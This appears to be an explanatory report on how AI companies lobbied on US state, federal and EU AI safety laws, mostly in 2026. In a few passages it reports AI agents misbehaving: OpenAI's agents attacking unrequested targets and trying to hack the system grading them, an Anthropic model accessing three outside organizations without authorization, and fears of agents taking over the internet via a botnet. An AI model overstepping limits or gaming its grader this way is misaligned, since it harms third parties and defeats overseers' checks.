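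WIRED first reported in April that Anthropic was lobbying against the bill. Cesar Fernandez, Anthropic's head of state and local government relations, told Fortune (2026) that transparency laws should not provide "a get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability". He exaggerated, because reckless developers would still have been liable, but he was right that the bill would have protected careless ones.

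The bill that Illinois did pass, SB 315, requires developers with more than $500 million in revenue to hire an independent auditor every year. It passed easily with support from both parties, OpenAI and Anthropic, the Daily Herald reported. In WIRED's *Illinois Lawmakers Just Passed America's Strongest AI Safety Bill*, AI safety experts said it would be the country's leading check on the power of the big AI companies. The rest of the tech lobby fought it hard, according to the NYU Stern center.

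Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on July 6, 2026. The law takes effect in January 2027, and the audits begin a year later, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins (2026). Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later violations. The law also gives the state sole power over AI regulation, so Chicago cannot write stricter rules.

The auditor checks only whether a company followed its own plan, so a company with a vague plan could pass easily. The audit would still be useful, because a company that promised a test and skipped it would fail, and until now the public has mostly had to take companies' word that they follow their plans.

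OpenAI's support for SB 315 was a change from 2025, when its trade association told California that audits were premature. Nine days after the signing, Lehane (2026) wrote in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* that OpenAI wanted every state to require published safety frameworks, incident reports and independent audits. He excluded "highly technical reviews", which he said belonged with federal experts.

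### Massachusetts: testing the models themselves

On July 23, the Massachusetts Senate passed a large economic development bill that would make leading AI developers submit their models to outside evaluators at least once every 120 days. A week earlier, the committee's version would only have set up a commission to consider outside auditors, according to the Massachusetts Senate's *Fact Sheet & Highlights*.

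The evaluators would look for catastrophic risks of about the same scale as those in the FRONTIER Act, and they would not have to rely on the developer's own guidelines. Their findings would be public, but the state could not use them to halt development. *OpenAI Warns of Confusion as Massachusetts Readies Crackdown* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the bill also includes a yearly compliance review like the one in Illinois.

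Anthropic backed a Massachusetts bill requiring independent evaluations of AI models, calling it "the clearest and strongest AI legislation in the country". OpenAI and Google opposed it, as The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill* reported in September. On August 18 and 19, OpenAI wrote to the legislators negotiating the bill and asked them to copy Illinois instead, according to Shopifreaks' *Anthropic backs a Massachusetts AI bill requiring independent model evaluations* (2026). Two safety groups, Encode and Secure AI Project, supported the bill, and Secure AI Project said it had also sent the negotiators a letter, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill*.

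Donnie Fowler, who leads OpenAI's state policy work, compared the Illinois audit to a yearly car inspection that checks the brake lights and wipers. He said the Massachusetts reviews would be like taking the engine apart and putting it back together every few months. The comparison makes the Illinois audit sound stricter than it is, because a car inspector works from the state's checklist, while the Illinois auditor works largely from the AI company's own. Fowler is right that the Massachusetts reviews would be much more intrusive. They would happen about three times a year, and each would require a company to give outsiders enough access to test dangerous abilities.

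OpenAI also warned that the reviews would delay cybersecurity models that could protect people from the risks that worry legislators. As Ryan describes the bill, the reviews happen on a fixed schedule, and the state could not block a model because of them. The delay would be more serious if every model had to wait for a review before release. The reviews might still slow a release by taking up the company's safety staff's time.

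OpenAI also argued that different state rules cause confusion. It had been less worried about this in Illinois, where it supported SB 315 even though the bill made state rules less uniform by adding an audit that neither California nor New York required. OpenAI can defend the distinction. Under the Illinois law, a company writes one safety plan and follows it everywhere, and the auditor checks that it did. The Massachusetts evaluators would apply their own standards, which might conflict with another state's. But that is an objection to outsiders setting the standard, and presenting it as a concern about confusion makes it sound more neutral than it is.

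Members of both chambers are still negotiating the bill in a conference committee and have until January 5, 2027 to agree on a text and vote on it, according to NEPM's *Pre-holiday crunch* (2026). State House reporter Alison Kuznitz told the station in November that outsiders had little idea where the negotiations stood. The Daily Hampshire Gazette's *Beacon Hill Roll Call, Nov. 23-27* (2026) reported that neither chamber held a recorded vote in the last week of November. Governor Maura Healey would also have to accept the safety rules. She left them out of her original proposal and is trying to attract AI companies to the state.

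### Do companies accept transparency and resist everything else?

The table shows each company's public position on each kind of duty. Where a company has not taken a later position on a duty, the table gives its position on SB 1047. A dash means the company has no clear public position. No state bill since SB 1047 would let officials stop a model, so the table leaves that power out.

| Company or group | Published plans and incident reports | Yearly audit of compliance | Outside evaluation of models | Liability for catastrophic harm |
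|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Backed SB 53 | Backed Illinois SB 315 | Backed the Massachusetts bill | Opposed the Illinois shield; offered limited liability in 2024 |
| OpenAI | Sought a way around state rules in 2025; backed them in 2026 | Backed Illinois SB 315 | Opposed the Massachusetts bill; prefers federal testing | Backed the Illinois shield |
| Google | – | – | Opposed the Massachusetts bill | Opposed SB 1047 |
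| Meta | Welcomed SB 53 after the signing | – | – | Opposed SB 1047 |
| Andreessen Horowitz | Criticized SB 53 | – | – | Opposed SB 1047 |
| Trade associations | Several opposed SB 53 | Business Software Alliance opposed audits in SB 53 | – | California Chamber of Commerce opposed SB 1047 |

OpenAI best fits the pattern of companies accepting transparency requirements but resisting liability and mandatory evaluation. Meta and Google also fit it, as far as their positions are known. Opposition to SB 1047 is weak evidence that companies resist liability in particular, because the bill contained many other duties. The pattern also has several exceptions.

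Anthropic, the largest of these companies, has backed every kind of outside check that these states have proposed since 2025, and it opposed the liability shield. It has become more willing to accept these checks over time. In 2024 it worried about the role of auditors in SB 1047, and in 2025 it endorsed SB 53 once the bill no longer required audits. It may have changed its mind as models became more dangerous, or it may expect evaluations to make it look good next to its rivals, or both. Its position on liability is also limited, since opposing a shield leaves ordinary negligence law in place and adds no new duty.

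OpenAI's support for compulsory audits and its willingness to have federal officials test its most advanced models are also exceptions. The latter suggests that it objects to states doing the testing more than to testing itself. Andreessen Horowitz and the trade associations are exceptions too, because they resisted even the mild duties in SB 53. OpenAI accepted state transparency rules only after California had made them law.

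That last exception suggests a better rule for OpenAI and Meta: they resist a state duty while legislators are debating it and accept it once it is law and resembles what they already do. Illinois does not fit this rule, because OpenAI supported the audit before it passed. Massachusetts will be a good test of OpenAI's motives. If the evaluations become law and OpenAI then asks other states to copy them, it probably wanted uniform rules. If it asks Congress to cancel them, it probably objected to the evaluations themselves.

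## What do AI companies ask of Congress?

OpenAI wants states to copy Illinois and leave close testing of models to federal officials, which makes sense only if Congress passes a law. In 2025 much of the industry simply wanted Congress to stop states from regulating AI. By November 2026 the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic were both proposing limits on how fast AI should advance, but only Anthropic's chief executive was asking Congress to impose them.

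### From blocking state laws to building on them

In March 2025 OpenAI asked the White House to shield AI developers from state laws in exchange for voluntary cooperation with the federal government. Andreessen Horowitz also wanted Congress to override state AI laws. In May the House of Representatives passed a budget bill with a moratorium that would have stopped states from enforcing most laws on AI for ten years.

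Amodei publicly opposed the moratorium. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes his later description of it as an attempt to prevent state regulation without passing any federal law. That description was accurate, because under the moratorium developers would not have had to give a safety plan to California or to any federal agency.

The Senate voted 99–1 on July 1, 2025 to remove the moratorium. The count exaggerates the opposition, because Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who had led the push for the moratorium, voted to remove it after a compromise collapsed. Semafor attributes the failure to opposition within the Republican Party. In December Trump signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order can't cancel a state law by itself, so the companies still needed Congress to do that.

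In June 2026 Trump signed another order, suggesting that developers share their newest models with the federal government for a 30-day review before release. A person familiar with the industry's thinking told Semafor that the order had not achieved what many companies hoped for, and that those companies were growing impatient as states got ahead of Congress. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, spent the next day on Capitol Hill promoting the company's own plan, which included a mandatory review of models.

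OpenAI called its new approach "reverse federalism". Congress would build a national law out of what the states had already passed, including the Illinois audit. Unlike the moratorium, this let OpenAI offer Democrats real rules in return for uniformity. The rules would add little to its obligations because it already had to follow most of them. But reverse federalism left open whether a state could later go further, and OpenAI and the Massachusetts Senate were soon arguing about that.

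Anthropic published its own framework that month. *Policy on the AI Exponential* accepted the duties in California and New York law and added regular risk reports and at least one independent evaluator for each developer. It also accepted preemption if it was "surgical". States could still regulate child safety, consumer protection and anything else outside the safety functions that the federal law covered. The federal law would replace state laws on those functions, such as SB 53, which Anthropic had endorsed nine months earlier.

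In his essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei moved from asking for transparency to asking for binding rules like those for aviation. He compared political institutions to Treebeard, the tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello.

Congress was slow here too. According to Semafor, Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, was reluctant to give AI firms anything that looked like a win, and many Democrats preferred to wait for the midterm elections. Caleb Max, head of the National Artificial Intelligence Association, a trade group, thought a law would "probably" not pass that year. Reps. Obernolte and Trahan published their discussion draft anyway, and it became the FRONTIER Act in July.

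### The September essay

On September 12, 2026, Amodei called for the whole industry to slow down. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gave two reasons. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since the summer because AI systems were increasingly helping to build their successors (recursive self-improvement). The second was the Hugging Face break-in, in which OpenAI's agents attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the system grading them. Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable group of agents with similar flaws could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

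He also said he had rejected a pause in 2023 because researchers could have learned little about the dangers of advanced AI from the weaker models of the time. Current models can deceive people and carry out cyberattacks, so he thought an extra year or two of studying them could greatly reduce the risk. This is a reasonable explanation for changing his mind, but it implies that a company should build dangerous models before slowing down to study them.

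Amodei proposed three steps. First, each developer would give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. Second, developers in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Third, governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian governments such as China's. Only the first step came with a clear request for a law. Anthropic committed to that step immediately and asked governments to require it of other developers.

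The second step also needed some help from government. Amodei wrote that some coordination was "legally challenging", presumably because antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors to hold back their products. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he argued that companies should set voluntary standards before Congress acts, because laws take time and AI moves quickly.

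Financial Express' *'We must slow the pace'* reported that Altman agreed the same day and promised that OpenAI would also give evaluators employee-like access. Elon Musk wrote that Amodei was "right" but made no comparable promise. AI shares fell after the essay. Washington reacted less. Stanton's *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (2026) reported that Republicans had followed Trump, who dismissed calls for regulation. PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) described the executives' warnings as running into "political intransigence".

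Trump responded with the voluntary accord that he and six chief executives signed later that month. AP notes that the accord left room for future regulation but that Trump has encouraged "self-policing". The White House has since taken a firmer approach to voluntary commitments. Hashim and colleagues report that in early December its SI Force (SI stands for superintelligence) gave frontier developers until December 31 to hire external safety auditors.

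### Who should set the standard?

On September 15, OpenAI supported parts of the FRONTIER Act, including its requirement for independent audits. It was the first time the company had backed a federal mandate for outside assessment, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. Chris Lehane announced the company's support at a meeting with lawmakers in Washington.

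OpenAI gave this support four weeks after asking Massachusetts legislators to drop their own outside evaluations. The two positions are consistent because the FRONTIER Act's original limit on the duties states could impose would probably have cancelled the Massachusetts evaluations. OpenAI was supporting a federal audit in a bill that would probably also have protected it from a stricter state one.

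OpenAI was the company most supportive of bipartisan talks in the Senate Commerce Committee, according to *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress* (Gold and Wu, 2026). Anthropic, Democrats and AI safety groups were skeptical because they thought the talks might let the industry police itself. Speaker Mike Johnson wanted a "partnership" with AI companies.

On September 16, twenty organizations and five individuals wrote to Senate leaders about what a federal law should contain. The signatories of the letter, which ARI (2026) published, included AI safety groups, Consumer Reports, Common Cause and the conservative Institute for Family Studies. At a minimum, they wanted binding safety standards set by the government, mandatory independent evaluations, and a federal law that states can exceed.

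OpenAI and Anthropic had already accepted the second demand. The first is harder for them to accept. A company's safety plan might say that it will release a model if two of its own experts judge the model unlikely to help someone make a bioweapon. An auditor under the Illinois law would check that two experts had signed off. Under a government standard, an agency could set how reliably the model must refuse requests for help with bioweapons, and a company that followed its own plan could still fail.

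The main argument against government standards is that officials may choose a bad test, or a good one that is out of date within months. That is a serious problem in a field that changes this quickly, but it is a stronger reason to let an agency revise its standards often than to have none. A company's own standard can also be bad, and the company has a commercial reason not to fix it.

### Anthropic's leaked bill

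Anthropic had criticized the Senate talks, saying they risked letting AI companies police themselves. Safety advocates made a similar complaint about Anthropic's own draft bill after Politico published it on October 16. Hashim describes the bill's main provisions.

The draft required outside evaluators to assess developers for catastrophic risk, but it had no licensing system or standards for evaluators, who could certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, predicted that evaluators would compete to offer the cheapest and "least bothersome" audits. A developer racing its rivals will prefer an evaluator that needs a week to one that needs three months, and nothing in the draft would have prevented that choice.

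Under the draft bill, the Commerce Department would have needed a federal court order to block a dangerous model. The court would have decided every question without deferring to the department or the evaluators, and it would have had to consider how the order would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode said the bill made him "viscerally angry" and pointed out that it did not require the court to consider the harm from leaving the model on the market.

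Anthropic had an understandable reason for involving a court. The Commerce Department had already used an export law to shut down two of Anthropic's models, and an administration that can block a model on its own authority can do so to punish a company it dislikes. The blogger Mowshowitz thought Anthropic feared enforcement against itself more than it feared that the government would be unable to enforce rules against everyone.

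Anthropic's draft put the burden on the government, and the developer could presumably have continued while the court heard the case. Congress could protect companies from political abuse less drastically by letting an order take effect immediately and giving the developer a fast appeal.

The draft would have preempted the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois, much as the FRONTIER Act then did. Anthropic's proposal went further and would also have barred state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Calvin thought this would probably make it harder to get a court order against a dangerous model than it is under existing law.

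The draft also gave the Commerce Department no power to set standards for evaluators or for safe models, so only Congress could have tightened the rules. Nat Purser of AVERI, a nonprofit that supports mandatory audits, argued that a law that overrides the states should at least create a federal system that can change over time. That argument is hard to answer, especially for a company whose chief executive describes political institutions as very slow.

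Even Hashim, who called the bill weak, thought it improved on the FRONTIER Act in some ways. The bill had good rules on security at AI companies, and it dealt with models that escape containment and with AI systems that do AI research.

*Anthropic's leaked AI bill sparks backlash* (Gold, 2026) reports that Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, called the preemption language "not precise enough" and said the company would revise it. He suggested that later proposals would address some of the other complaints. Imprecision could explain the clause on state courts, which a drafter could have written too broadly by accident. It explains the rest of the draft less well, because the requirement to go to court was a detailed procedure that somebody had to choose.

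### Amodei's five principles

On November 30, four weeks after Democrats won both houses of Congress, Amodei outlined a federal law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). The outline has five principles, which would apply only to frontier developers. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* gives the details.

1. Developers would assess risks whenever they began training a new frontier model or using it internally, as well as when they released it, and would report serious incidents.
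2. Government agencies or licensed private testers would examine models for dangers in biology, cybersecurity, national security and loss of control. Regulators could block the training, internal use or release of a model that posed an unacceptable risk.
3. Every developer would give outside evaluators employee-like access, as banks do for some of their supervisors.
4. A developer would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help build its successor.
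5. Regulators could block models that passed certain levels of capability without matching improvements in safety. A qualified agency would choose the levels, and Amodei suggested no numbers.

The fourth principle was the newest. After a developer finished a much more capable model, its engineers would have to wait 60 days, or 90 under the longer option, before using it to work on the next one. An agency could extend the wait. The engineers could use the new model for safety work immediately, and they could still use older models to build the next one. The wait is meant to give people time to find a model's flaws before engineers use it to design its successor.

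Andrew Yoon of CivAI, a safety nonprofit, said that the waiting periods would still let the industry get dangerously close to full recursive self-improvement, according to Common Dreams. His concern is partly supported by the fact that a wait of 60 to 90 days would allow four to six generations of models a year if each one followed as soon as the last wait ended. Training and testing would lower that number, but AI is shortening those steps too. The wait would matter more as a way to stop companies from rushing. The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’* quotes Amodei calling his own company's six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. A company that waited 90 days while its rivals did not could lose most of its lead, which is a good reason to make the rule compulsory for everyone.

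Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, objected that nobody knows how to reliably judge how dangerous a future model will be. They warned that Amodei's approach could let companies continue dangerously "with a stamp of approval". This objection is strong against the second and fifth principles, which depend on measuring danger, but weaker against the waiting period, which requires regulators to judge only whether a model is much more capable than earlier ones.

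Amodei also reversed parts of Anthropic's October draft. He now wanted a federal law to be mainly a floor, with states free to go further in most areas, and regulators to be able to block models. He wrote that developers should be liable for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care, and that following a safety law should not protect them from lawsuits. Mowshowitz, who often criticizes Anthropic, strongly agreed with him about preemption and liability.

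Bullock agreed with much of the essay but said that people should judge Anthropic by its actions. He noted that the company's lobbyists had supported only one federal safety bill, which did little of what Amodei was now proposing. Rep. Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, wanted to go much further, and in September he and Senator Bernie Sanders had introduced a bill to ban AI that exceeds human intellectual abilities and to pause advanced development until Congress passes comprehensive rules. Amodei rejects a pause because he thinks it would let authoritarian states get ahead. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) described a "chilly reception" for his proposals outside Anthropic.

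### OpenAI's alternative

Hours after Amodei's essay appeared, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published their own, *People must remain in control of the future*. It proposed limits on how far AI should exceed human intelligence. The limits could rise as safety techniques and human abilities improved, but developers would have to show that they had enough safeguards before passing each new level of capability. Altman and Brockman argued that the standards must be shared, because otherwise a careful company loses ground to its rivals. They said OpenAI had paid "a real competitive cost" for pausing its most advanced training in September without knowing whether other companies were being as careful.

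They suggested measuring capability mainly by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts the next word. A common measure would help, and Amodei welcomed the idea. But Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has admitted that the score is hard to compare between companies and does not capture the gains from some newer techniques, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*. Outsiders also cannot check OpenAI's figures, because they come from its internal code.

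The two essays start from the same worry but differ on who should enforce the limits. Altman and Brockman wrote about standards that AI companies would share and gave the government no specific role. They did not say who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the agreement. Their argument about competition suggests that this is a serious gap, since the first company to break a shared standard gains the most. Amodei argued that one company ignoring voluntary rules could endanger the public, so he wanted compulsory ones.

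OpenAI backed a mandatory review in June and federal audits in September. Altman and Brockman did not ask Congress for anything in their November essay, but that does not show that the company opposes a federal law.

### How the requests compare with the bills

Three bills with real enforcement powers were before Congress by early December, and each would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department. A dash in the table means accounts of a proposal describe no rule on that point.

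| Proposal | Binding safety standards | Power to block a model | Liability | State laws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's draft bill, October | None | Only through a federal court | – | Overrides state frontier laws |
| Amodei's principles, November | An agency sets capability levels that require matching safeguards | Regulators can block training, internal use or release | Keeps existing law, based on reasonable care | Mainly a floor |
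| OpenAI's positions, June to November | Standards shared among developers | No regulator named | Backed a shield in Illinois | Build the federal law on state ones |
| FRONTIER Act, revised | None | Emergency suspension | – | Overrides only weaker laws |
| MONITOR Act | Licensing | No release without approval | – | Does not override stronger laws |
| SAFE AI Act | The government sets them | Commerce secretary can block a release | Developers pay for models' unintended actions against others | Does not override stronger laws |

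Amodei's principles are closest to the SAFE AI Act. Both would put evaluators inside companies, let officials block models, and limit how quickly AI can improve itself. The SAFE AI Act would also let the federal testing center CAISI require a certain level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think this power, together with the bill's limits on growth in capabilities, would let CAISI ban fully automated AI research. Amodei's waiting period is milder and more predictable, because a developer would know in advance roughly when it could continue.

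Amodei's proposal and the SAFE AI Act differ most on liability. Suppose a developer takes every reasonable precaution and its agent still breaks into a hospital's computers without being told to. The hospital would probably lose its lawsuit under Amodei's rule, because the developer was not careless, but the developer would have to pay under the SAFE AI Act. A company sure of its safety measures would have less to fear from the Act's stricter rule, but no developer controls its models well enough to be that sure.

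Bullock suggested testing Anthropic by having someone write the bill that Amodei's essay describes and asking the company to say publicly whether it supports the bill. The SAFE AI Act is close enough to that bill to serve as the test. Objecting only to its liability rule would be consistent with the essay, but objecting to its blocking power or its treatment of state laws would be a return to Anthropic's October position.

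OpenAI faces a similar test over the FRONTIER Act. Lehane supported parts of the bill when it would have blocked states from imposing new duties. Lau and colleagues report that Trahan's revision dropped this preemption and added disclosure and audit rules for recursive self-improvement. Obernolte had not signed on to the changes. OpenAI should be willing to back the revised bill if its support for federal audits does not depend on preemption.

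### Google, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and the trade associations

Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia accepted voluntary auditing when their chief executives signed Trump's accord. The signatures are weak evidence of which binding rules these companies would accept, since a company could sign whether it wanted strict rules or none.

Google, Microsoft and xAI have made their own proposals, which Common Dreams found less detailed and less restrictive than Amodei's. The Business Software Alliance and the Information Technology Industry Council backed the June draft, but we can infer little from that about their view of the December bills, which offer companies almost none of the preemption that made the June draft attractive.

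Max, of the National Artificial Intelligence Association, told Semafor in June that his group's "biggest hope" was for Congress to produce a framework that Trump would endorse. He thought Trump would need to overcome opponents on the right, such as his former adviser Steve Bannon, who wants stricter rules.

Nvidia has lobbied mainly on exports. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, lobbied for months before the Trump administration agreed in December 2025 to let it sell H200 chips to approved customers in China, according to Lau and colleagues. Anthropic and OpenAI, by contrast, support three bills that would require closer tracking of chips sold abroad, restrict sales of chipmaking equipment to China and ban sales of Nvidia's more advanced Blackwell chips there for 18 months, The Business Times reports. Lawmakers are trying to attach the bills to a defense bill that must pass by the end of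 2026.

Anthropic and OpenAI can easily support these bills, which would cut Nvidia's sales and keep the chips from Chinese competitors. The bills also help the case for domestic safety rules. Opponents of those rules often argue that slowing American companies would let China catch up. Amodei answers that the United States can slow China by other means and has enough of a lead to take precautions.

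### What Congress can pass

Democrats will hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate from January, by Lau and colleagues' count. Overriding a Trump veto of a safety bill would take 290 votes in a full House and 67 in a full Senate, so about 31 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators would have to join every Democrat. The SAFE AI Act has one Republican backer so far.

Any strict law probably needs Trump's signature, and Trump prefers that companies police themselves. This gives the companies' requests more weight, because a president who worries about holding back the industry would find it harder to veto a bill that the largest developers had asked him to sign. But a company can also safely praise a strong bill that it expects Trump to block, so support for a bill that is close to becoming law would be much better evidence of what a company wants.

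## How did companies respond to the EU AI Act?

The European Union already has the kind of AI law that Congress is still debating. Its AI Act puts binding duties on companies that develop general-purpose AI models, and since August 2, 2026, the European Commission, the EU's executive arm, has been able to fine companies that break them. By then, AI companies had been lobbying on these rules for years. OpenAI's chief executive had said the company might leave Europe, and three governments had tried to replace the duties with self-regulation, apparently at the urging of two European start-ups.

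### OpenAI's 2022 white paper

The European Commission proposed the Act in 2021 as a law mainly about how people use AI. Systems for certain uses, such as screening job applicants, count as "high-risk" and must meet strict requirements on transparency, traceability and human oversight. Under this draft, a system built without a particular use in mind would not automatically have counted as high-risk. The Mozilla Foundation points out that this would in effect have exempted the developers of general-purpose models from several requirements. OpenAI objected when lawmakers considered closing this gap.

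*OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (Perrigo, 2023) describes a seven-page white paper that OpenAI sent to EU officials in September 2022, one of several documents TIME obtained through freedom of information requests. OpenAI argued that GPT-3, its main language model at the time, was not high-risk by itself, though customers could use it in high-risk ways. It asked lawmakers to drop an amendment that would have made a system high-risk if people could mistake its text or images for human work. It wanted exemptions for uses such as drafting job descriptions, or drafting exam questions that a person would then check. It also wanted developers to be able to update a model quickly for safety reasons without waiting for a long official assessment.

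The last request was sensible, because a developer that finds its model giving instructions for making a poison should be able to fix it the same day. The request to keep general-purpose models out of the high-risk category is harder to judge. Google and Microsoft had also argued that the strictest duties should fall on companies that use AI for high-risk purposes. A developer can't oversee every employer who uses its model to rank job applicants, but if the model ranks women lower, the employer can't retrain it. A law that puts every duty on the employer therefore misses the company best able to fix the problem.

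OpenAI got most of what it wanted in the version of the Act that the European Parliament approved in June 2023. Parliament left out the amendment, did not treat general-purpose systems as inherently high-risk, and created a separate category of "foundation models" with lighter requirements, which OpenAI supported. "They got what they asked for," Sarah Chander of the advocacy group European Digital Rights told TIME. This doesn't prove that OpenAI caused the changes, since Google and Microsoft lobbied for similar ones.

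Daniel Leufer of Access Now, another digital rights group, summed up the white paper as "trust us to self-regulate". He had a point, because OpenAI listed its own safety measures as a reason not to class its models as high-risk, and a company that already takes such measures loses little if the law requires them. The high-risk category would also have brought requirements that OpenAI had not volunteered for, but OpenAI could have proposed something in between. A Commission official who knew about an earlier meeting with the company complained that it "did not tell us what good regulation should look like".

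### Altman's threat to leave

In London on May 24, 2023, OpenAI CEO Sam Altman said the company would try to comply with the EU's rules for high-risk systems, but "if we can't, we'll cease operating" (Perrigo, 2023, *OpenAI Could Quit Europe Over New AI Rules, CEO Sam Altman Warns*). Eight days earlier, he had asked the US Senate for an agency that would license the most powerful AI systems.

DW's *OpenAI CEO rolls back threat to quit Europe over regulation* (2023) reported that Sam Altman withdrew the threat two days after making it, tweeting that OpenAI had "no plans to leave". Kim van Sparrentak, a member of the European Parliament who had worked on the Act, said that lawmakers would not be "blackmailed", according to The Decoder (2023). The Decoder also doubted that OpenAI had ever planned to leave a market of more than 500 million people to Google.

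That doubt seems justified. Altman withdrew the remark almost three weeks before Parliament voted, without having won any public concession. But he had called the Act "not inherently flawed", and his remark applied only if OpenAI was technically unable to meet the rules. Those rules never became law for general-purpose models, so it is unknown whether OpenAI would have left.

### Mistral, Aleph Alpha and self-regulation

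Parliament's lighter duties were still binding, and in late 2023 some governments tried to change that while the EU's member states were negotiating the final text with Parliament. At a November 9 meeting, some member states opposed any rules for foundation models, and Parliament's representatives reportedly ended it two hours early, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2023).

France, Germany and Italy then agreed on a joint paper that proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct", according to Inquirer Technology's *Germany, France, Italy reach pact on future AI regulation* (2023). The word "mandatory" was misleading, because companies could choose whether to sign up and the rules would bind only those that did (The Decoder, *France, Germany and Italy join forces to propose unified AI regulation*). Signatories that broke their promises would not have faced sanctions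 at first.

Taylor Wessing and the constitutional law blog Verfassungsblog (2023) attribute the paper to pressure from national AI companies, especially Mistral in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany. Companies mostly lobby ministers in private, so it is hard to tell how much these two changed the governments' minds and how much the governments already wanted to protect them.

Smaller companies led the resistance, which doesn't fit the usual account of regulatory capture. Their proposal would also have helped the largest companies, because OpenAI and Google could have declined to sign too.

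AI experts warned the German government on November 28 against dropping foundation models from the Act. The final text, adopted in 2024, kept binding duties for their developers. Every developer of a general-purpose model must document it, give information to businesses that build on it, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Developers of the most advanced models, which the Act describes as posing "systemic risk", must also test them for weaknesses and misuse, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft and hacking.

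Companies that publish their models' weights get a partial exemption from the paperwork. Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) notes that this exemption does not cover models with systemic risk. Small developers of open models therefore got some relief, but the three governments lost on the main point.

### Who signed the code of practice

The Act kept codes in a weaker role, as a way for companies to show they are obeying the law. Independent experts wrote the code for general-purpose models, and nearly 1,000 people and organizations took part, according to *EU publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Hill, 2025). Two watchdog groups, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, complained in April 2025 that model developers had more direct access to the drafters than civil society groups did.

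The European Commission published its code of practice for general-purpose AI in July 2025. The code has three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, and the last applies only to developers of the most advanced models. The Commission says in *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) that companies that sign get less paperwork and more legal certainty than those that prove compliance in other ways. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and 16 others have signed the whole code. The 16 include Mistral and Aleph Alpha, which had reportedly wanted self-regulation.

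OpenAI cited its promise to sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI as grounds for the exemption it sought from California's rules. Google signed the code but warned that parts of the Act could have unintended consequences. xAI signed only the safety chapter. It called other parts of the Act and the code "profoundly detrimental to innovation" and the copyright provisions "clearly over-reach", according to The Decoder's *Google agrees to sign the EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). xAI may have had a financial reason to oppose the copyright rules, since a summary of training data can help copyright owners find out whether a company has used their work.

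Meta refused to sign any part of the code of practice. Joel Kaplan, its global affairs chief, said in July 2025 that the code created legal uncertainty for developers and went far beyond what the Act required. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer who represents model developers, says that the Commission's AI Office, which enforces these rules, now expects companies either to have signed the code or to comply with its three chapters in another way. If so, Meta faces much the same standard as the companies that signed, and Kaplan's complaint that the code goes beyond the Act has become more important. Meta's refusal still leaves it freer to argue in court that the Act does not require a particular measure.

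Meta did join a separate EU code on labeling AI-generated content in 2026, according to Bug's *I Meta prihvaća nova europska pravila za označavanje AI generiranih slika*. More than 180 organizations have signed that code, which does not cover how companies should test their most powerful models.

In October 2026 Meta said that its newest model, Muse Wonder, matched ChatGPT and Claude. It had not said whether it would publish the weights. Constantin (2026), in *Meta says its new Muse model has reached the AI frontier*, says that decision will determine how Meta files in Europe. But if the model is as capable as Meta says, it very likely counts as a systemic risk, and publishing the weights would then not exempt Meta from the documentation duties.

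### What signing has meant since enforcement began

The AI Office can now run its own tests on a model, order the developer to fix it, and in serious cases restrict its availability in the EU. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual revenue, whichever is higher, so a company with $50 billion in annual revenue could be fined up to $1.5 billion. California's SB 53 caps fines at $1 million per violation.

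The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, 2026. It asked some of the most advanced developers how they protect their models from theft, how much access they give outside evaluators and how they monitor the use of released models, according to Euractiv's *EXCLUSIF : L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. Separately, it asked more than 30 companies about copyright. If a company ignores a request, the office can send a second one and then impose a fine.

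OpenAI and Anthropic received these questions even though both had signed the code. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarizes Euronews reporting, says the AI Office sent the requests because it found the documents the companies had voluntarily disclosed insufficient. The requests followed the Hugging Face break-in by OpenAI's agent and an Anthropic model's unauthorized access to three outside organizations.

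Cooperation may still have helped some companies. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, said some developers did not get a request because the Commission had already been in close contact with them. The Commission has not named the recipients, so outsiders can't check whether it has treated Meta differently from the companies that signed.

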